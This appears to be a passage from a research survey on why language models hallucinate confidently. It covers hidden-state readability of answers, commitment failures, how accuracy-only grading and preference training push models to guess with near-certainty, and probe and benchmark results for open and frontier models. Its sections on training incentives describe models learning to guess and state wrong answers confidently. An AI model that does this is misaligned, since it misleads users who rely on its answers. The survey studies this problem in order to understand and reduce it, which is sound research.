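Llama-3.1-8B answered 66% of TriviaQA questions correctly all six times and 31% incorrectly all six times, leaving 3% that were harder to classify. Certainty misalignment, the class that corresponds to CHOKE, made up a small share of the facts the models knew. For base Mistral with neutral prompts, the published rates imply a share of about 1% on TriviaQA and 4% on Natural Questions.

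Different models mostly failed on different facts. Among facts that two models both knew, the Jaccard similarity of their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16. Errors scattered independently over 5% to 10% of the facts would give 0.03 to 0.05, so some of the errors have a common cause, perhaps a misleading association in shared training text. But most of them seem to depend on the particular model, which is hard to explain by widespread misconceptions.

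### The contest at the first token

If a model holds the right answer but gives another, the error must arise during generation, and the first word of the answer matters most. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, entropy was highest at the first answer token. Entropy at that token separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer.

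In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a separate paper with the same main title, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) distinguish "reading" an answer from "writing" it. An answer is readable if its first token can be decoded from the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. The model writes the answer if that token has the highest final score among tokens that contain letters or digits. Ruscio and Thompson gave 500 questions from PopQA, a set built from database facts, to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

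The right token counted as readable if it outscored all its decoys, which were up to eight right answers to the same kind of question about other subjects. The logit lens found readable answers in 23% to 42% of failures, a corrected version of the lens in 33% to 43%, and a trained probe in 27% to 31%. A control probe of the same design, trained on random labels, found them in 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from picking one of nine candidates at random. Only 10% to 16% of failures were readable by all three methods. Each method therefore found no readable answer in most failures, and the methods often disagreed about the rest.

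Ruscio and Thompson next asked what it would take to make the right token win. A token's logit depends on how far the final hidden state $h$ extends along that token's direction. If $W_a$ is the right token's vector in the output matrix and $u_a$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, then

$$z_a=\pi_a\,\|W_a\|,\qquad \pi_a=\langle h,u_a\rangle$$

They call $\pi_a$ the support for the answer. In each failed run, they set it to $T$, the median among the model's successes. This also changes the logit of the wrong token $b$ that had been winning, because the two directions usually overlap. The wrong token stays ahead if

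$$z_b+(T-\pi_a)\langle u_a,W_b\rangle>T\,\|W_a\|$$

Suppose both vectors have length 1, the right token has a support of 10, the wrong token has a logit of 14, and the right token's support is typically 16 in successes. The edit adds 6 to the right token's logit, bringing it to 16. If the overlap is 0.3, the wrong token's logit rises by 1.8 to 15.8, just below the right token's. If the overlap is 0.5, it rises by 3 to 17, and the model still ranks the wrong token higher.

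The edit put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Lowering the wrong token's support to the level typical of its counterparts in successful runs worked in only 3% to 8%. These errors thus had more to do with weak support for the right answer than with unusually strong support for a wrong one. Common tokens had an advantage, but removing the direction associated with word frequency recovered only 2% to 5% of right tokens.

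None of this shows that the model had the answer, because the researchers supplied the direction. The same method could presumably push a model toward Toronto. If the edit worked by releasing knowledge the model already had, it should work best on readable failures. But among pairs with similar initial margins, it worked less often on readable failures in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points when readability was measured with the logit lens.

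A correct first token usually did not lead to a correct answer. When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation, the first token was right in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. Many names start with a token such as "Jean" or "San", and the edit does not affect the steps that decide how the name continues. If a model had the whole answer and merely failed to start it, the correct first token should be enough. By that standard, about a third of these failures were failures to start, and in the rest the model was missing more than the first token.

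### How much probability the right answer had

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, look for the right answer in the output probabilities. A correct answer can start with several different tokens, so they add up the probabilities of all first tokens $S_c$ that begin an accepted name for the answer $c$:

$$P_{\mathrm{mass}}(c)=\sum_{v\in S_c}p(v\mid x)$$

In one example, the correct answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C", which begin different spellings of that answer, have a combined probability of about 0.5. Greedy decoding instead picks "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it is the most probable single token at 0.31.

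An error counts as a commitment failure if the right answer's probability mass is at least 0.2. In nine assistant models, such failures made up 16% to 47% of errors on short factual questions, and the share grew with model size. These figures may overstate how often large models have the right answer when they err, because they include every case in which the wrong answer starts with the same token as the right one. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model outputs Adam Levine, all the probability of "Adam" counts toward Adam Smith. About 80% of commitment failures are of this type, and the last column below excludes them.

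| Assistant model | Commitment failures, share of errors | With a wrong first token, share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 10.2% |

Some of the omitted errors may be real failures of selection, since we can't tell from the first token alone whether the model favoured Smith or Levine. Still, the clear cases are at most about a tenth of errors, though they are more common in larger models, at least among the Llama models.

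The clear cases are also hardly ever confident errors. If the right answer has a mass of at least 0.2, a wrong first token can have a probability of at most 0.8. The average probability of the wrong first token ranged from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen assistant to 0.57 in the largest, and stayed near 0.3 in base models of every size. An answer with one token at 0.57 would need at least ten more at nearly 1 to reach an average of 0.95. Confident errors are more likely among wrong answers that begin like the right one, but there the mass is the weakest evidence of whether the model had the right answer. In assistant models of 70 billion parameters or more, when the first two tokens fit the right answer but the full answer was wrong, as with "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington", entropy at the second token was only 0.05 to 0.10.

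### Knowing the facts and still choosing wrongly

The experiments so far used open models, most of them small. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model must choose between the two names. Separate questions test the model on how the deciding fact applies to each person.

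With little or no reasoning before the answer, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37% for DeepSeek. More reasoning cut Claude's rate from 24% to 6% and DeepSeek's to 11%, but helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all. Across all settings, 36% to 80% of errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Errors nearly disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, so comparing the two people was not the difficulty.

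Gemini's 80% figure is less striking than it sounds, because the model knew both facts for 98% of the questions in that setting, so most of its errors were bound to be on those questions. Comparing error rates is more informative. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 erred on 6% of the questions for which it knew both facts and on 37% of the others. Lack of knowledge therefore explains much of the error, but not all of it.

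Hu and colleagues suspected that a strong association with the wrong person overrides the deciding fact. Fame alone does not explain the errors, since every model did better when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They suggest that specific links, such as one between a person and a prize, cause the errors. They call this evidence behavioural because they could not see inside the models or count associations in the training data.

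In these tests a model had the facts from which the right answer follows, but not necessarily the answer itself. Hu and colleagues did not report the four large models' confidence, but they did run detectors on the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B. On questions for which that model knew both facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance, so the model's wrong choices varied about as much from sample to sample as its right ones.

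Other work also finds that large models store more than they recall. According to Yeom and colleagues, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested facts individually and found that recall was the main bottleneck even in frontier models, the most capable available.

### Whether the readable answer plays any part

An answer that can be read from the hidden states may play no part in producing the output. For example, Regina's high rank at layer 16 could come from the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. Regina may simply have been one of the words the model associates with Saskatchewan, without the model having identified it as the capital.

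Ruscio and Thompson's decoys do not rule this out. For a question about Saskatchewan's capital, the decoys would be other capitals, such as Edmonton or Winnipeg, and Regina could outrank them merely because it is in Saskatchewan. A stricter test would also include wrong answers that belong to the same subject, especially Saskatoon. Yu, Li and colleagues found that probes can learn a model's preference instead of the truth, which raises a similar doubt about probes that judge complete answers.

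Researchers usually respond by changing the model's internal states and checking whether its output changes. *HACK* tested steering, which adds the average difference between the states for right and wrong answers at 48 attention heads. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. The difference supports *HACK*'s division of errors into these two types, since steering cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. But steering left 79% to 87% of the errors on known facts uncorrected.

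In runs that went on to fail, Ruscio and Thompson removed the right token's direction from the layer where it was most readable. The token's final margin over its rival fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. This does not prove that the network was using the information, because each layer adds to the existing hidden state, so part of what is present at a middle layer goes straight through to the output. If the direction was the one that the output matrix uses for that token, removing it would lower the token's score even if no later layer had used it. They also caution that the selection of readable cases for this test still needs checking.

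Their more convincing experiment used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. They found 18 to 45 such pairs per model. About three-quarters of the way through the network, they replaced the hidden state in the failing run with the one from the successful run. The model then produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the replacement came from a different question. So by that depth, the successful run's state already held most of what the model needed to begin the answer, while the failing run's did not.

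A model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it under one prompt but not another. This evidence supports that version of the view but counts against a second version, in which the network reaches the right answer during a single failing run and then replaces it at the end. There is much less evidence for the second version.

### Confident errors that this view leaves out

The view does not apply when the model does not hold the right answer. The models in *HACK* were wrong in all six trials on 29% to 32% of TriviaQA questions and 60% to 64% of those from Natural Questions. Some of these wrong answers may be as certain as CHOKE errors, like the guesses from surnames in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

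This view also leaves out false memories. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer and shows no knowledge of the right one, so we cannot infer from the existence of CHOKE how common such errors are. When a model repeats a wrong answer in every sample and under every wording, the answer could come from a false association as strong as a true one, as Cheang and colleagues propose. A probe might still rank the right answer first, as Gekhman and colleagues found for 9% of their questions, but this would show only that the model can recognise the right answer.

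The Saskatoon error could fall into either category. If Qwen3-8B answers Regina when asked for Saskatchewan's capital in a different format, it has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it the first time. If it answers Saskatoon every time, the only sign that it holds the right answer is Regina's rank at layer 16.

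## The view that training adds the confidence

Qwen3-8B may represent several cities as possible capitals of Saskatchewan without settling on one, right or wrong, and training may have taught it to output one of them with near-certainty. The probability of 0.987 would then depend more on what training rewards than on what the model has learned about the province. Huang and colleagues defend this view with measurements, and Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives supports it.

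### Errors that begin in doubt

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining. They reason that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The language model acts as judge, and a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that

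$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. If a calibrated model misjudges 30% of statements about birthdays, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, at least 59% of the birthdays it states must be false.

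They derive a simpler rule for facts that follow no pattern. The hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The rule builds on Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen once indicates how many remain unseen. The later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, cites follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship.

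However, like Guo and Li's theorem about limited memory, these results do not explain why a model would be nearly certain of a wrong answer, and they hardly apply to a fact as common as Saskatchewan's capital. They predict errors that the model is uncertain about. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Something else must therefore make models confident in some of their wrong answers.

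### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which beats declining. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess earns $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, and declining is better. In general, if an answer has probability $p$ of being right and an error costs $L$ points, answering pays only when

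$$p-L(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Cost of an error | Answer only if more certain than | Score of a 10% guess | Score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may score such an admission below an answer that contains factual errors. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure, and developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores. Kalai and colleagues do not regard hallucination as inevitable, since a model can abstain. They propose adding error penalties to the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question.

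Two OpenAI models illustrate the incentive to guess. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher if only accuracy is scored. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

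GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it originally answered, but on only about 9% of the extra questions it answered when told to guess. So the model had a usable signal of its own uncertainty, and a change of instructions was enough to hide it. This is good evidence that a model can be uncertain and answer anyway, though it does not show how much probability the model gave those answers.

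The argument is weaker where it connects benchmarks to training. Kalai and colleagues show what the scores reward, but not how much the scores influenced any developer's training. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how serious an error would be, so a model that behaves well under a stated penalty might still guess too often in ordinary use.

### From a guess to near-certainty

A model can guess without being sure, so the incentive to guess does not yet explain a probability of 0.987. But the same scoring can also produce near-certainty. Suppose a model's information supports three answers with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. If it outputs each in proportion to its chance, it is right with probability

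$$0.4^2+0.35^2+0.25^2=0.345$$

If the model always outputs the first answer, it has a 40% chance of being right. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, so it will push the first answer's probability toward 1, although the answer's chance of being right is still 40%. A model trained this way on many questions could learn to concentrate probability on one answer in general.

This step, which Kalai and colleagues do not take, creates a difficulty for their remedy. With an error penalty of 1, a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right still scores highest by giving that answer every time. Penalties would stop a model from answering when it is likely to be wrong, but they would not make its token probabilities match its chances of being right. That would require rewarding the model for reporting its confidence accurately.

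### Confident errors before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of post-training by comparing the base and assistant versions of five models on their 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The last two columns below show what share of the answers with an average probability of at least 0.95 were wrong, calculated from Huang and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant | Increase | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, assistant |
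|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The base version of Mistral-7B gave 2,475 answers with a confidence of 0.95 or above, and 97 were wrong. The assistant version gave 5,499, and 1,366 were wrong. Post-training thus led to a net increase of about 3,000 confident answers, and wrong answers made up 42% of that increase. All of the base models in the table, but none of the assistant versions, stayed within the 5% error rate that calibration allows at this confidence level.

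The errors seem to be real, since two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed 493. Most recurred in all ten samples at temperature 0.7, which suggests a firm preference for the wrong answer. In a separate test of Mistral's assistant, however, the share that recurred fell from 68.4% at temperature 0.7 to 44.1% at temperature 1.

A second experiment followed Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, through its training. The model's developers published a copy after each stage. They trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program could check.

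| After | Confident errors | Share wrong at 0.95 or above | Entropy at first token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| Examples | 258 | 8.1% | 2.82 |
| Preferences | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| Checkable rewards | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length cannot explain the rise. A second series, from Mistral-7B to an assistant called Zephyr, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 because the middle version answered in sentences of about twelve tokens, which lowers the average probability. They then rose to 655. Huang and colleagues point out that entropy at the first token fell at both stages. But the first token of a long sentence is often a word like "The", so its entropy may have little to do with the answer.

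### Prompts and counts that do not match

The comparison between base and assistant models used different prompts for each. The base models saw an instruction and two solved examples before each question. The assistants saw the same instruction in their usual chat format, without examples. To separate the effect of the format from that of the weights, Huang and colleagues also gave assistants a "bare" prompt, which they describe as identical to the one for base models, but their appendix shows that it contained only the question.

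| Model | Base | Assistant, chat format | Assistant, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the added errors, but their numbers do not support this. With the bare prompt, about half of the increase remained in Mistral, a third in Qwen and only 15% in LLaMA. Format is therefore not the whole cause, but the missing examples could have moved the figures either way. A clean test would give the assistants exactly the prompt that the base models had. The Tülu series partly makes up for the lack of such a test, because its three later versions are all assistants and confident errors still more than tripled from the first of these to the last.

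Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in each of the five pairs. A less accurate model makes more errors, some of which will be confident, but this explains little of the rise in confident errors. Mistral's total errors grew by 22%, while its confident errors grew fourteenfold.

The disagreement between tables is more serious. In the main results, Mistral's accuracy falls from 52% to 42%, but in a breakdown by benchmark it rises from 36% to 48% on the same number of questions. In that breakdown, 1.1% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 15.4% of the assistant's. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of confident errors rises 35.4-fold in one table and 10.0-fold in another. The rate rises everywhere, and by at least tenfold in all these comparisons, but the exact multiples are not reliable.

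GPT-4, a much larger model, provides independent support. It was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning, according to an OpenAI plot reprinted by Kalai and colleagues.

None of these comparisons tracks individual answers. If the base version of Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon a probability of 0.5, post-training sharpened an existing preference, which might come from a false association. If the base version gave it 0.01, post-training changed the answer as well as the confidence. Measuring the base model's probability for each of the assistant's confident errors would show which case is more common.

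### What the last layers show

If post-training adds the certainty, it might be visible inside the network. Huang and colleagues applied the logit lens to confident answers from Mistral-7B and measured the margin, the top token's lead over the runner-up. The margin stayed at or below 0.3 for about the first 85% of the layers. Within three more layers it passed 4, a margin that corresponds to odds of 55 to 1. They infer that overconfidence emerges only at the end of the network.

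But confident right answers followed the same course. In Mistral's assistant version, errors settled on their final token at layer 28.4 of 32 on average, and right answers at layer 27.3. The depths were almost the same in the base version. If a small margin in the middle layers indicated doubt, it would indicate equal doubt about facts the model recalls correctly. The late rise is better understood as how this instrument registers any confident answer. It is at least as consistent with Cheang and colleagues' view that false and true associations take the same route as with the view that training adds the confidence. The appendix also reports much lower entropy at layer 16 in assistants than in base models, so post-training affected more than the last layers.

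The logit lens also showed that in confident errors on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the right token's median final rank was 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the median ranks were 6 and 5, respectively. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models do not retain a hidden right answer, at least for obscure facts.

This goes beyond what the logit lens can establish, because the lens can miss information that a probe would find. In the same work, probes on Mistral's hidden states separated confident errors from confident right answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 at layers 16 and 24. It is unclear which answers those hidden states came from, because the test used 2,000 confident errors, but one set of results is labelled as the base model's, and that model made only 97. The probes show that the hidden states for right and wrong answers differ, but they do not reveal the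 right answer. The difference is consistent with some uncertainty remaining in the hidden states when the model's output is confident, although the probes could also be detecting how familiar the subject is.

### A ceiling on the margin

Huang and colleagues trace the added confidence to the mathematics of preference training. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss for a pair, and its slope, are

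$$\mathcal L=-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The slope is never zero, so training always has a reason to widen the gap. They present it as a theorem that, for facts the model lacks, this drives the top token's margin to infinity.

The theorem's claim is too strong. The slope shrinks quickly, from $0.5\beta$ at the start to $0.018\beta$ when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 4. Training can also widen the gap by making the rejected answer less likely, without necessarily making the model sure of the preferred one. And the result applies to the pairs used in training, while the confident errors occur on other questions.

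Their remedy puts a ceiling on the gap. It replaces $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and

$$M_{\max}=3.8\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{H}{\ln|V|}\Big)$$

where $H$ is the starting model's entropy at the first token and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, the slope is zero and training leaves it alone. The ceiling is lower when the starting model was uncertain, but not by much. With Mistral's 32,768 tokens, it is 3.8 at zero entropy and still 2.85 at an entropy of 3 nats.

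They tested it on the assistant version of Mistral-7B, which made 1,615 confident errors before any further training. After eight passes through 3,000 preference pairs, the model made 2,409 with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the ceiling, which is 35.3% fewer. Accuracy was 47.6% with the ceiling and 43.8% without it. The ceiling prevented the damage from prolonged training on the same pairs, but it left nearly all the confident errors that were already there, with only 56 fewer than in the starting model. After a single pass, it led to 2.4% fewer errors than ordinary DPO, and in Qwen3-8B it had no clear effect.

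### A familiar name as a switch

Post-training also affects whether a model answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set, many with a recognisable meaning. Some directions were active for names about which the model could recall facts, and others for names it did not recognise. Adding a "known" direction made the assistant invent facts about unknown subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss, and adding an "unknown" direction made it refuse questions about subjects it knew. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the model could already recognise names before post-training. Post-training apparently taught it to use that ability to decide when to refuse.

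In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favour declining to answer are active by default, and a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress them. Wrong answers arise when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write.

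On this account, the switch responds to the name, not the particular fact. Saskatchewan is a familiar name, so the model would answer whether or not it was sure of the capital. This may also be why Huang and colleagues found confident errors most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, since models may recognise many of these names without having learned much about them. The switch explains only why the model gives an answer, so something else must explain why the probability is concentrated on one city.

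Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the source of hallucination in single neurons, the units that make up the MLP steps. In several open models, including Mistral and Llama models, fewer than 0.1% of neurons were enough to predict hallucinations, even on kinds of questions not used to select them. Strengthening these neurons made models more compliant in general, for example by accepting false premises in a question. Hallucination may thus partly come from a tendency to give the user an answer even if it is false. That fits the idea that training rewards guessing, but the same neurons already predicted hallucinations in the base models, so post-training may have strengthened a tendency from pretraining instead of creating it.

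### Wrong answers from the leading models

The strongest current models are much larger than those Huang and colleagues measured, and outsiders usually cannot see their hidden states. Outsiders can still count how often these models answer wrongly when they could decline, and how often they repeat the error.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four of the best models at the time. They tested a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. The error rates below follow from the published scores.

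| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For three of the models, the safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors. Those errors were uncertain, and the model gave a different answer when asked again. In Claude Opus 4.5, two-thirds of the errors remained, probably because the model had already declined a third of the questions, including many on which its answers would have varied. The remaining errors need not all be confident, since an answer with a probability of 0.7 will come up twice in a row about half the time.

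Stating the penalty made the models decline more often, but with a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by declining every question. Misunderstanding the rules therefore does not fully explain their overconfidence.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. In later results on that first version, published in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*,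 Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and scored 43, so it got 24% wrong.

The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a score of 67. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it does not have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. This may be sensible when a wrong answer loses one point, since any answer with a better than even chance of being right is then worth giving. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the same answers would score $79-9\times12=-29$.

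Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon behave very differently from Claude Fable 5.2. They give wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they do not get right, so at most 4% of all questions. Knowledge alone does not produce such a low rate. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third on this measure with 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The contrast between Claude Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models suggests that developers now have considerable control over how readily a model guesses. It does not show how much probability the models gave to their remaining wrong answers, or whether those answers come from guesses or false memories.

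## Whether hidden states track truth, recall or the test set

If the hidden state behind "Saskatoon" contains some sign that the answer is false, a probe could catch the error even when Qwen3-8B gives that answer a high probability. Results conflict on whether hidden states contain such signs. The best probe that Cheang and colleagues trained on LLaMA-3-8B had an AUROC of only 0.69 for errors that draw on what the model has learned about a person. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report scores of up to 0.97 on popular misconceptions, which ought to be among the hardest errors to detect.

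Both results can be right because the probes used different material. Cheang and colleagues tested names that the model generated, while Cho and colleagues tested sentences written for a benchmark, which the model only read. A probe may also score well by detecting something that correlates with correctness in one particular test, such as a well-known subject or cautious wording.

### True and false sentences

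Early research on this question used simple statements. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small network to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of the language models that read them. One true statement was "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", and false versions replaced the correct answer with a random one, such as 34. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and confirmed an average accuracy of about 83% on topics missing from the network's training data.

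Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that a simpler method works at least as well as a trained linear probe. The method subtracts the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, then measures how far a new state lies along the resulting direction. In the same year, Bürger and colleagues described a small set of truth directions shared by several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

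These sentences are a weak test of confident error. A model trained on any chemistry will assign a low probability to 34 as the atomic number of hydrogen, so a probe may be detecting low probability rather than falsehood. When Servedio and colleagues used false substitutes that were plausible by the model's own predictions, average probe accuracy in Llama 2 fell to between 74% and 77%, depending on the training set. This is still well above chance, which suggests that low probability explains only part of the result.

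### One shift from wrong to right

Cho and colleagues studied 11 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. Each model read the 817 TruthfulQA questions paired with right and wrong answers, one answer at a time, and a linear probe predicted from the last token's hidden state whether the answer was right. The probe scored 0.80 on GPT-2, 0.97 on Llama-3.2-3B, and at least 0.91 on every model with a billion or more parameters. Because each question appeared with both right and wrong answers, the probe could not succeed by recognising hard questions.

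To test how much of the hidden state matters, they trained a probe on only the few directions that vary most with the label. The best number of directions was between 2 and 8 in every model. Scores fell when more were added, in GPT-2 from 0.76 at 3 directions to 0.62 at 32. They conclude that correctness takes up a very small part of the hidden state. The small dataset may partly explain the drop, because with about a thousand examples, each extra direction makes it easier for the probe to fit noise. The main probes also scored up to 0.07 higher than probes on the best small set of directions in nine of the 11 models, so some useful information may lie outside those directions.

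Within those few directions, a very simple rule did as well as a trained probe. Let $\mu_c$ be the average state of the right answers and $\mu_i$ that of the wrong ones. The score for a new state $x$ is

$$\mathrm{conf}(x)=\frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}}{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}+e^{-\|x-\mu_i\|}}$$

A hidden state at a distance of 3 from the average state for right answers and 4 from the average for wrong answers scores 0.73. In nine models, this rule came within about 0.02 of the probe. It also reached 0.72 to 0.91 on the full hidden state, without selecting any directions, so the two averages do differ.

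This result bears on Cherukuri and Varshney's proposal that each common misconception has its own basin. If wrong answers formed several groups in different places, a rule with several centres for them should do better than a rule with one. In Qwen2-7B, it did slightly worse, scoring 0.886 with two centres per class and 0.897 with three, compared with 0.913 with one. These differences are smaller than the spread between test runs, about 0.04, so they don't establish Cho and colleagues' claim that extra centres do harm. They also give no sign that extra centres help.

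Separate clusters of errors could still exist. Suppose states have two coordinates, and answers about food lie near 5 on the second coordinate while answers about history lie near −5. In both subjects, wrong answers have a first coordinate of 0 and right ones have 1. The wrong answers then form two distant clusters, but a method that keeps only the coordinate related to correctness will find a single group at 0. The result is therefore compatible with many clusters of errors, provided that right answers to the same questions form matching clusters a short and constant distance away. It counts against misconceptions that each shift wrong answers in a different direction. Even that evidence is limited, because the test uses at most three centres for a benchmark that covers hundreds of misconceptions.

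Cho and colleagues also changed the hidden states. Qwen2-7B answered 56% of 617 new questions wrongly with its states unchanged, 52% with the strongest push they tried toward "correct", and 61% when they pushed the other way. Pushing in random directions changed the rate by less than a point. Across six models, the difference between pushing toward "correct" and pushing away from it was 3 to 10 points. An answer counted as right if it shared more words with the benchmark's right answers than with its wrong ones, so steering could have changed the style of some answers more than their truth.

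In another test, erasing the direction from the hidden states of five models lowered the probes' scores to about 0.50. This confirms that linear probes depend on the direction, but it does not show that the models do, because the test measured detection and not what the models would have answered.

### Better than asking only on misconceptions

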